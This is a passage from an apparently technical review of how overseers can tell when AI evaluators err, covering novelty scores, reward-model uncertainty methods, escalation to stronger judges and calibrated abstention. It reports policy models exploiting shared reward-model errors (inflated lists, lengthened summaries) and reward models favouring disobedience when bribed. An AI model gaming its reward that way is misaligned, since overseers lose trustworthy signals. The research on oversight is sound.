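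The most worrying failures were on images that looked familiar. In the LabelMe photo collection, part of VLCS, nearest-neighbour distance accepted 98% of images, but accuracy on them was 27 points lower than on familiar data. No score at any threshold raised accuracy on LabelMe to the familiar level. On DomainNet's quick drawings, the same measure accepted 78% of images, and accuracy on them was 48 points below the familiar level. The rejection rate alone would have given an overseer no warning on LabelMe and a mild one on the quick drawings.

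Six of the nine classifiers used training methods designed to make them robust to new domains. None was consistently more accurate than the baseline, a standard network trained to minimize its average error, either inside the accepted region or when no inputs were rejected. At least on these datasets, robust training didn't make unfamiliarity a better guide to competence.

Müller and colleagues also tried to choose a threshold that would restore accuracy to its level on familiar data. They used familiar data to estimate the probability of an error at each score, then rejected new images for which this probability exceeded the average error rate on familiar data. With ViM, accuracy usually reached the familiar level, but coverage was low. With the largest logit, accuracy often fell short. The method assumes that a given score implies the same error rate in both domains. By the two-worlds argument,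 this can't be confirmed from unlabelled images.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the main objection to such scores. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these need not include the features that make an input new. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a known image only 54% of the time.

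Across 14 models trained on the ImageNet photo collection, confidence scores based on logits or softmax accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Familiar photographs containing several objects, meanwhile, received low confidence because more than one label was correct. Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. Even a detector given examples of both kinds, and using features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, ranked more than 5% of familiar–unfamiliar pairs the wrong way round.

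In an experiment on text, BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on familiar data. The confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets. But one of these, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its inputs was the correct decision if BART classified them correctly.

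An overseer needs a score that ranks errors above correct verdicts, whether or not that score detects novelty. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, every test image came from an unseen domain, so a perfect novelty detector would have rejected all of them, including the nine cartoons that the classifier labeled correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise argues for directly measuring how well scores detect failures, including failures under shifts that leave the correct label unchanged.

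*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out mathematically how detecting novel inputs differs from deciding which verdicts to accept. The best possible novelty detector ranks inputs by p_new(x) / p_familiar(x), the ratio of their densities in the two sources. The best score for deciding which verdicts to accept is the expected error on x, as in Chow's rule. The density ratio depends only on where inputs come from, while the expected error depends on the model and the correct labels, so the two scores need not agree.

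They also compared fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each. They ranked the methods by how well they identified regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect model would avoid. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by usefulness for rejecting errors. Its correlation with the rankings by detection of unfamiliar images was only 0.18 for images similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 for very different ones. The correlation between detecting unfamiliar images and rejecting errors therefore can't have been more than about 0.45. Detection and regret were more strongly correlated, at 0.64 and 0.47, on a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages.

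The reply preserves the goal but weakens the case for many newer scores, because their inventors tested them on the other task. For example, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that better detection will help systems identify "inputs beyond their competence", but supports its method with results on separating image datasets. Some training methods that improve detection can also harm an evaluator. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, training a classifier to be unsure about unrelated images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 points.

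An overseer could use both kinds of score, with one threshold for unfamiliarity and another for confidence. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and unfamiliar images similar to the training data, maximum softmax alone gave an average selective error rate of 20.3% over all levels of coverage. Adding nearest-neighbour distance lowered it to 19.7%. With very different images, the rate fell from 36.8% to 33.5%. These gains are optimistic because the best pair of thresholds is chosen using the labels, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. Mahalanobis distance alone did much worse than softmax alone, with rates of 34.0% on the similar images and 46.5% on the very different ones.

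### From image classifiers to evaluators of text

Much of the image evidence comes from tests on classes for which the classifier has no label. A network trained only to label animals must be wrong about a digit, so detecting the digit also detects an error. A judge that grades essays "pass" or "fail" can still be right about an unfamiliar essay, because the correct verdict is always one of its options. Results that count every unfamiliar input as an error therefore don't apply to such a judge. Müller and colleagues' main experiments, in which the classes stay the same, are a closer match.

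Maximum softmax transfers most easily because it needs only the reward model's scores for the two responses. For responses a and b, the larger preference probability is σ(|r(a) − r(b)|). Energy is harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to both scores changes the energy but not the verdict. The trust score and copying neighbours' labels are both of little use in pairwise comparisons with randomly ordered responses, unless the features capture how the two responses differ.

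Measuring distance also requires a reference set and access to features. The developer of a reward model has both, and some reward models include distance from the training data in their uncertainty estimates. An overseer who rents a language-model judge usually has neither. The judge may have been trained on a large part of the public internet, so an essay far from the overseer's labelled examples may still resemble the judge's training data. The overseer can still measure distance from the calibration set with a separate embedding model. A large distance means that the certified error rate may not apply, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the judge is wrong.

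The choice of embedding can matter a great deal. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, accepted an image classifier's verdict only if enough training images lay within a set distance of the input in a separate model's embedding. They measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain, averaged over levels of coverage. For one classifier that was right 70% of the time, the strongest embedding model achieved 45% of the possible gain and the weakest 19% on the same test images.

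Text may also produce more failures like those on the LabelMe photographs, where inputs look familiar but accuracy is low. For example, a famous puzzle with one number changed would probably pass a distance check. The check could also reject an easy question written in a rare dialect.

An overseer can use Müller and colleagues' requirement as a test in the new domain by labeling a random sample, sorting it by unfamiliarity and checking whether the evaluator's accuracy falls as unfamiliarity rises. A sample of 100 may be too small. The evaluator might be right on 45 of the 50 most familiar inputs and 40 of the 50 least familiar, but a gap at least that large would arise about a fifth of the time even if unfamiliarity made no difference.

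## Experiments on the uncertainty of reward models

Several methods use a reward model's features and training data to estimate the uncertainty of each verdict. A Bradley–Terry model already provides a preference probability, so the additional estimate is useful only if it helps find pairs that the model gets wrong and a stronger evaluator would get right.

### Why a single score has no definite uncertainty

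Since preferences determine only the difference between two scores, two reward models can agree on every preference and still give very different scores. Suppose they score responses a and b to the same prompt like this:

| | Score of a | Score of b | Lead of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Both models assign a probability of 95% to *a*. But their scores for *a* have a standard deviation of 3.5, so an overseer who used that spread to measure uncertainty would think the models disagreed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that taking the median or minimum score across models is meaningless for the same reason.

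To fix this, they add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(a) + r(b))². This pulls the two scores towards opposite values, which would be 1.5 and −1.5 in both models here. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty in its ensembles and describes it as a crucial step that developers often overlook. But the penalty acts only on training pairs, so the models' constants may still differ on unfamiliar prompts. Measuring the uncertainty of the lead itself is safer, and in this example that uncertainty is zero.

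### Five ways to estimate uncertainty

The simplest estimate is the **reward margin**, the absolute difference between the two scores. It takes no extra computation, and adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it. But it can't distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from disagreement among people, and a model can still give a large margin to a pair unlike any in its training data.

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained with different random seeds, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores. Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so developers often train several small output networks on top of one frozen language model, or several adapters (small sets of extra weights) inside one model. Monte Carlo dropout uses even less compute. It runs a single model many times, switching off a different random part of its features each time.

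The **Laplace approximation** replaces the ensemble with a formula. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the score is a weighted sum of a response's features z, and a bell curve around the best weights represents other weights that fit the data almost as well. The uncertainty of a score is then

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z_a − z_b)(z_a − z_b)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training pairs and λ is a small constant. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and 99 training pairs differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with one unit of the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with a unit of the second has an uncertainty of 1, because the training data contain no information about that feature's weight.

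The problem of the constant takes another form here. A feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses in a pair, so it makes both scores look uncertain even though it cancels out of their difference. Using z_a − z_b instead of z in the formula avoids this.

A reward model with a **predicted variance** outputs a mean and a variance for each score. The variance describes noise in the reward, so it is closer to a measure of disagreement than of ignorance. It is also hard to learn from preferences, because more noise and a smaller gap between the two mean scores both move the predicted probability towards 50%, so a single label can't distinguish a large, noisy gap from a small, certain one.

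The **spectral-normalized Gaussian process**, or SNGP, makes a model less confident as an input moves away from the training data. Xu and colleagues apply it to a pairwise reward model in four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and both responses together and turns them into features h. Spectral normalization limits how far a layer can stretch its inputs, which helps to keep distances between features meaningful.
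2. A fixed random layer turns h into 4,096 cosine features φ, and a weighted sum of these gives the raw lead g.
3. After training, one more pass through the data computes a matrix Σ, which records how well the training pairs cover each direction of φ. The uncertainty is u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), which is close to 1 where coverage is good and grows where it is poor.
4. The preference probability is σ(g / u).

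A raw lead of 3 gives a probability of 95% when u is 1 and 88% when u is 1.5. Dividing by u never changes which response wins. In this design, g represents disagreement among people and u represents the model's own uncertainty. This requires features that reflect relevant differences, but Xu and colleagues normalized only a linear layer in the network's last block. Earlier layers could already have mapped an easy pair and a difficult one to nearly the same place.

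### Escalating the most uncertain pairs

Xu and colleagues trained their model on 6,766 preference pairs from the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They included every pair in both orders to prevent a bias towards one position, and gave pairs with a stronger recorded preference up to three times the weight. Compared with an otherwise identical model, the uncertainty layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

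They then sent every pair with u above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of the combined system.

| Benchmark | Pairs escalated | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
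| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, escalation by uncertainty closed 38% of the gap between the reward model and the judge with 9.2% of the calls. On RM-Bench, it closed 69% with 44.1% of the calls. The judge was 20 points more accurate than the reward model on RM-Bench, so an ideal router could have matched the judge by escalating only about a fifth of the pairs.

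The combination can be more accurate than either evaluator alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model was right on 95.8% of pairs and the judge on 95.5%, but together they reached 98.3% when 42.5% of all pairs were escalated. The two evaluators evidently made different mistakes there, and u helped to choose between them. On safety questions, where the judge was less than two points better than the reward model, escalating the same number of pairs at random did slightly better than escalating by uncertainty (91.6% against 90.0%).

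The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. Escalating 24.1% of RewardBench pairs took 540 seconds when they were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Random escalation took the same amount of time as uncertainty-based escalation when it sent 42.5% of the pairs to the judge, but it was still 1.5 points less accurate.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Xu and colleagues didn't compare u with the reward margin, which any reward model already provides, or with a rule based on topic. Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and coding, where it rose from 54.2% to 78.3%. Sending all the mathematics and coding pairs to the judge, and no others, would have given an average of 85.5%, though perhaps with more calls. The experiment shows that u finds errors better than chance does, but not how much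 of this comes from recognizing difficult subjects.

### Does better routing train a better model?

Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model on 19,456 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the training signal for a response was its average lead over the other three. This method needs only differences between scores, so a pairwise reward model is sufficient.

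On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons with an older GPT-4. Escalating 18.3% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, while escalating a similar share at random raised it to 28.5%. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so they overlap. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% with escalation by uncertainty and 26.0% with random escalation. On MT-Bench, the best score with escalation by uncertainty was 7.71 out of 10, and one of the random runs matched it. The results mostly favour escalating by uncertainty, but the evidence that it improves training is much weaker than the evidence that it improves verdicts.

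The design assumes that the stronger judge is reliable. During training, Xu and colleagues converted each of its verdicts into either a tie or a lead of 2 points, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The judge's accuracy on the hard subset of RM-Bench was only 78.9%, so some of its mistakes would enter training with too much confidence. They suggest estimating the judge's uncertainty as well, and passing the most uncertain pairs to people.

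Later work has found that escalation saves more when the cheaper evaluator is already good. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models that pass items to the larger model Claude Opus when their confidence is low. When the weak model Kev-4B judged first, this routing beat random escalation by 1.5 to 5 points, but it had to escalate 80% of items to come within a point of Opus on LLMBar. With a stronger model, pplx-decider 1.2, routing matched Opus's 91.7% accuracy on LLMBar by escalating 17% of items, at 21% of the cost. On JudgeBench, the same system escalated 41% of items and was still about three points less accurate than Opus.

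Some evidence also weighs against using the margin to route. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that routing by the margin between a language-model judge's scores captured only 5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 26% for routing by the width of confidence intervals the judge supplied. A reward model's margins may behave differently from a judge's, so this result doesn't settle the comparison missing from Xu and colleagues' study.

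### Model size and starting point matter more than the method

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions: 20 small output networks on a frozen model, 8 adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, and the Laplace approximation. The comparison leaves out SNGP, predicted variance and the reward margin. The researchers trained the reward models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Some reward models started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models.

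Each method gives every score an interval, and a preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Larger models were generally more accurate and had a larger share of preferences that were both confident and correct, but the share that were confident and false fell more slowly than the correct share rose. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from size to greater overconfidence in larger models.

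The Laplace approximation usually performed best, but it did worse than the output networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen gained most from starting with a Skywork model, since they can't improve the features they receive. With a general Qwen3 model as the starting point, adapters and dropout did better because they also adjust the underlying model.

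The finding about starting points may reflect the amount of training data. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 95 times as many as the largest dataset in the comparison contains. A new reward model that starts from one of them benefits from all those preferences.

The rankings also depend on a score that an overseer might not choose. If T and F are the numbers of true and false preferences, and CT and CF are the numbers of these that are confident, the score is

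CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 pairs. If it is confident on 530 pairs, of which 30 are wrong, its score is 500/880 − 30/320 = 0.47. If it were confident on every pair, its score would rise to 850/880 − 150/320 = 0.50, but the selective error rate for an overseer who accepts only confident verdicts would also rise, from 5.7% to 15%. The score may suit developers who want many usable preferences for training, but an overseer should compare selective error rates at the same coverage.

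Calibration results were more uniform. The gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was generally below 10 percentage points for all four methods. Smaller models kept most predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest. All of these results come from RewardBench, where no model was being trained that could learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

### Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

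When a language model trains against a reward model, it tends to learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models would detect such responses. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them separate the effect of sharing pretraining from that of sharing preference data.

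The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but differed more when choosing the best of many responses. Given 16 candidate summaries, pairs of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Chance agreement would be about 6%. Models with shared pretraining also tended to make the same overestimates. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, others from the same pretrained copy scored that summary's improvement over a random one at 89% of the first model's estimate, and models from different copies scored it at 76%.

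Ensembles were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above a baseline 85.3% of the time for selection with a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for an ensemble with separate pretraining.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared serious errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers did. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement between members.

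Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate the same way. They expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout, because it doesn't account for distance from that data. SNGP is meant to fix this, but it can only work if the exploited feature moves a response away from the training data in the model's feature space, and a list of ordinary sentences might not move it far.

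Pretraining the same architecture separately on the same kind of text still adds only modest variety. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared different model families in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, like "freedom", and models built on Gemma to words about relationships, like "love".

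To find the cause, they trained reward models from both families on the same preferences with the same settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 preference pairs. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more, and even that didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of them.

The members of an ensemble built entirely on Llama would probably share that family's leaning and so disagree little about it. Adding Gemma and Qwen members would reveal the leaning, but part of the ensemble's uncertainty would then come from a difference in values. More preference data or a stronger judge would not necessarily show which member was right.

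### Confidence when prompts or responses change

Two studies from 2023 tested how changing a reward model's inputs affects its confidence. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used a small reward model that compares summaries of English texts. They translated the source text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

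| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries at random. As the summaries became moderately garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When the summaries were almost entirely garbled, confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on the original data. They acknowledge that the correct label may no longer mean much for such text. The moderate range matters more to an overseer, because unfamiliar but readable responses are much more likely in practice than random words.

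Strange source texts, even completely random ones, reduced accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. A model that can still choose the better summary without a readable source must be judging largely by the summary itself, perhaps by its fluency. Such a model would struggle to notice when a fluent summary describes the wrong text.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect the shifts with the energy of the two scores. This ranked a pair with translated summaries as less familiar than an original pair 73% of the time, but only 63% of the time when just the source text was translated. Xu and colleagues' later method, unlike energy, is unaffected by the arbitrary constant for each prompt. On average, u was higher on their two benchmarks than on the training data, but they did not test it on translated or garbled text.

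Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, covered a much wider range with 69 distribution shifts. They trained reward models based on LLaMA, with up to 30 billion parameters, on one kind of task and tested them on another. A model trained only to judge Python programs was 84% accurate on questions about American history. But models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and they favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions.

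Many of these errors matched a simple rule of preferring the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to a language model. The largest reward model chose the lower-perplexity response on 70% of test examples and the response that followed the instruction on 66%.

The cause is less clear. If the models had learned during training that predictable text is usually correct, those trained on data where this was more often true should have followed the rule more closely. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). They suggest the models may instead rely on features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, which happen to correlate with low perplexity. The overlap with the rule's mistakes grew with model size, although the largest model was at most about ten times the size of the smallest.

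Confidence poorly predicted accuracy on the 15 most difficult shifts. Standard training gave 94% accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data, but a calibration error of 0.37 on the new tasks. Methods that read a verdict from the language model's internal features had calibration errors of about 0.3, and the most accurate of them was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. A preference for predictable text may be one reason some evaluators give AI text higher rewards. If so, it would be a particular problem for an overseer comparing human and AI writing.

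These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), their Bradley–Terry design remains the default for reward models, but some leading developers have moved to evaluators that write out their judgments. DeepSeek-V4 uses the model being trained to grade responses against a rubric, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament. Neither developer has reported whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

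## Experiments on language-model judges that may abstain

A reward model outputs two scores that an overseer can compare, but a language-model judge answers in words, so an overseer who wants it to abstain when it isn't competent to decide must first extract a measure of its confidence. Several recent systems combine such a measure with a threshold fitted on labelled data, which keeps the error rate among the verdicts they accept below a target. The number of verdicts they can accept depends mostly on the confidence measure.

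### Five confidence signals

Suppose a judge has to answer "A" or "B" to say which of two responses is better.

| Signal | How to compute it | Typical runs per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B", rescale them to add up to 1, and take the larger | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number from 0 (total guess) to 1 (certain) | 1 |
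| Agreement across runs | Run the judge repeatedly with random sampling and take the share of the most common verdict | 5 |
| Simulated annotators | Show the judge examples of one person's preferences, repeat with other people's examples, and average the token probabilities | 5 |
| Agreement after a swap | Show the responses in both orders and check whether the same one wins | 2 |

An overseer can also convert a token probability p into an entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The entropy is 0 for a certain verdict and 0.69 for an even split, but it ranks verdicts in the same order as the probability does.

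Judges often favour the response in a particular position, and a single token probability can't reveal this. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) therefore show the judge each pair in both orders, average the two probabilities that response A wins, and take the entropy of the average. A judge that puts 90% on whichever response comes first gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These average 0.5, so the uncertainty is at its maximum despite the judge's confidence in each order. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 average 0.85, which has an entropy of 0.42 nats. This position-neutral score can't distinguish a biased judge from a close pair, because a judge that gives A 50% in both orders also gets the maximum.

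Simulated annotators come from Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*. They noticed that a judge can be as accurate as a typical person and still overestimate how often the majority of people will agree with it. Their confidence is

max over verdicts y of (1/N) Σ p(y | input, examples from annotator j),

where the sum runs over N annotators. It falls when different people's examples lead the judge to different verdicts.

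### How well the signals separate right from wrong

A common measure of separation is the probability that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one. Badshah and colleagues measured it on 2,000 pairs from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, three benchmarks with human preferences. The table gives the average over the three.

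| Signal | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 49% | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| Simulated annotators (votes only) | 64% | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Agreement after a swap | 67% | 69% | 73% | 72% |
| Token probability | 70% | 71% | 75% | 74% |
| Position-neutral entropy | 71% | 78% | 76% | 75% |

The position-neutral score was best for every judge, but for Llama it beat the ordinary token probability by less than one point on each benchmark and required twice the compute.

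Stated confidence was useless for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, even though it often looked well calibrated. On MT-Bench, Llama's stated confidence had a calibration error of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for its token probability. A judge can appear well calibrated by stating roughly its average accuracy every time. In the extreme case of Skywork-Critic, a specialized judge, stated confidence had a separation of exactly 50% on all three benchmarks, and its calibration error was always about equal to the judge's accuracy minus 50 points. Those numbers fit a constant confidence of 50%, perhaps because the judge never gave a usable number.

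Token probabilities contain more information but are badly overconfident. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72.4% of pairs and had a calibration error of 21.7 points. The small model Mistral-7B had a separation of 46%, slightly worse than chance.

Simulated annotators reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 9.5 points and raised its separation from 64.2% to 72.3%. Most of this improvement didn't require real preferences. When the researchers labeled the examples at random, the calibration error was 11.3 points and the separation 70.5%. On summaries, random labels again removed most of the calibration error, but only real preferences noticeably improved the separation, from 73.1% to 75.5%. Averaging over varied prompts seems to reduce overconfidence by itself.

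The poor result for simulated annotators in the table comes from a cruder version of the method. Badshah and colleagues counted the annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, and with five votes between two responses, confidence can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. This also weakens their comparison with the full *Trust or Escalate* method, which accepted only 17–23% of MT-Bench pairs when it used these votes.

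Agreement across five runs has the same three levels, and it did no better than chance in five of six tests. For the smallest judge, however, the majority verdict from those runs was right on 84.3% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 73.8% for the position-neutral verdict. If the five runs were draws from one distribution over "A" and "B", their majority would usually match the more likely option, so the repeated runs probably differed from the position-neutral setup in some other way, such as letting the judge reason first. The test is therefore weak evidence against repeated runs in general.

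### A cascade from cheap to strong judges

In the main system that Jung and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. The system abstains if GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either. The researchers fitted a threshold for each judge on 500 labelled pairs, using the Clopper–Pearson bound and fixed-sequence testing. An error is a disagreement with the human label. The method should meet the target error rate for at least 90% of calibration sets.

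On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the cascade accepted 55.7% of pairs and met its target error rate of 10% in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 15%, it accepted 63.2% of pairs with an average error rate of 14.2%, and met the target in 91.0% of splits. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% would have covered 95.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, but met the target in only 0.1% of splits.

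With five simulated annotators, the Chatbot Arena cascade cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4-turbo once per pair. With one, it cost about two thirds as much, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

At a looser target error rate of 20%, a cascade with one simulated annotator accepted 77.6% of pairs and was wrong on 19.8% of them, at about a fifth of GPT-4-turbo's cost. GPT-4-turbo alone was wrong on 22.2% of all pairs. Abstaining on more than a fifth of the pairs lowered the error rate by only 2.4 points, so the main benefit was the lower price.

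The theory predicts success rates just above 90% when calibration and test data come from the same source. Splitting one dataset at random makes the two parts exchangeable, so these tests check that the procedure works as intended but can't show whether it would work in a new domain. The 1,000 splits also reuse the same pairs, so they are not independent experiments. Coverage is the more informative result, because no theorem predicts how many verdicts a judge can safely keep.

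### SCOPE and the cost of a weaker guarantee

SCOPE uses a simpler rule to choose its threshold. For a target error rate α, each correct verdict accepted on the calibration set adds −α to a total, and each wrong one adds 1 − α. SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. At a target of 10%, the rule requires at least ten accepted verdicts if none are wrong, or 20 if one is wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence would require 29 and 46, respectively.

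SCOPE needs less evidence because its error rate only has to meet the target on average over calibration sets. The table shows coverage at a target error rate of 10%, with half of each dataset used for calibration.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
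| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 13.9% | 20.0% | not tested |
| JudgeBench | 2.3% | 11.4% | not tested |

The average error rate was 9.7–9.9% on the first three benchmarks, 9.4–9.5% on the safety pairs and 5.2–5.9% on JudgeBench, but the rate varied a lot across splits. On the safety pairs, the 7B judge's error rate had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so it must often have been above 10%, although chance in the test half explains part of the spread. The averages also appear to count a split as having no errors when the judge accepts nothing, which would make the JudgeBench figures lower than the error rate among accepted verdicts.

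The guarantee is also flawed. The proof treats the new input as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the system has chosen a threshold, but only the calibration items influenced that choice. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of inputs and its uncertainty score is random. Then, at any threshold, an average of 12% of accepted verdicts will be wrong, which exceeds the 10% target. Yet the system will accept some verdicts whenever the judge is right on the ten calibration items with the lowest scores, which has a 28% chance. The experiments, which use an informative score and 1,000 calibration items, show no sign of a large excess, but an overseer who needs a guarantee should use the Clopper–Pearson method.

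Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a baseline that uses ordinary token probabilities as its scores. The baseline accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping the error rate on the calibration data at the target. SCOPE's threshold rule is stricter, so with the same scores it could not accept more verdicts than the baseline. The gain must therefore come from SCOPE's position-neutral score.

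Random mistakes in the calibration labels make the system abstain more, because even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong on the mislabelled items. When the researchers reversed 10% of the labels at random, the Llama judge's coverage on RewardBench fell from about 93% to 14%, while its error rate, measured against the correct labels, fell to 1%. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If human raters and the judge both favour long answers, the judge's mistakes will look like correct verdicts.

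### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues asked judges whether short answers to factual questions were correct. If the entropy of the first verdict is above one threshold, the system searches the web with the original question and gives the judge the top three results. If the entropy of the second verdict is below another threshold, the system accepts that verdict. Otherwise it abstains.

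The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They tested four judges, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They fitted both thresholds together on half of the questions. The table shows coverage when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

| Questions | Target 20%, no search | Target 20%, with search | Error rate with search | Target 10%, with search | Target 10%, corrected for threshold search |
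|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 63% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 4% | 0% |

The last column shows how much the Bonferroni correction reduces coverage at this stricter target. With up to a million threshold pairs, certifying an error rate of at most 10% would require 160 accepted verdicts instead of 29, even if the judge made no errors. An overseer could instead choose the thresholds on half of the calibration items and run a single ordinary test on the other half, which would probably preserve much more coverage.

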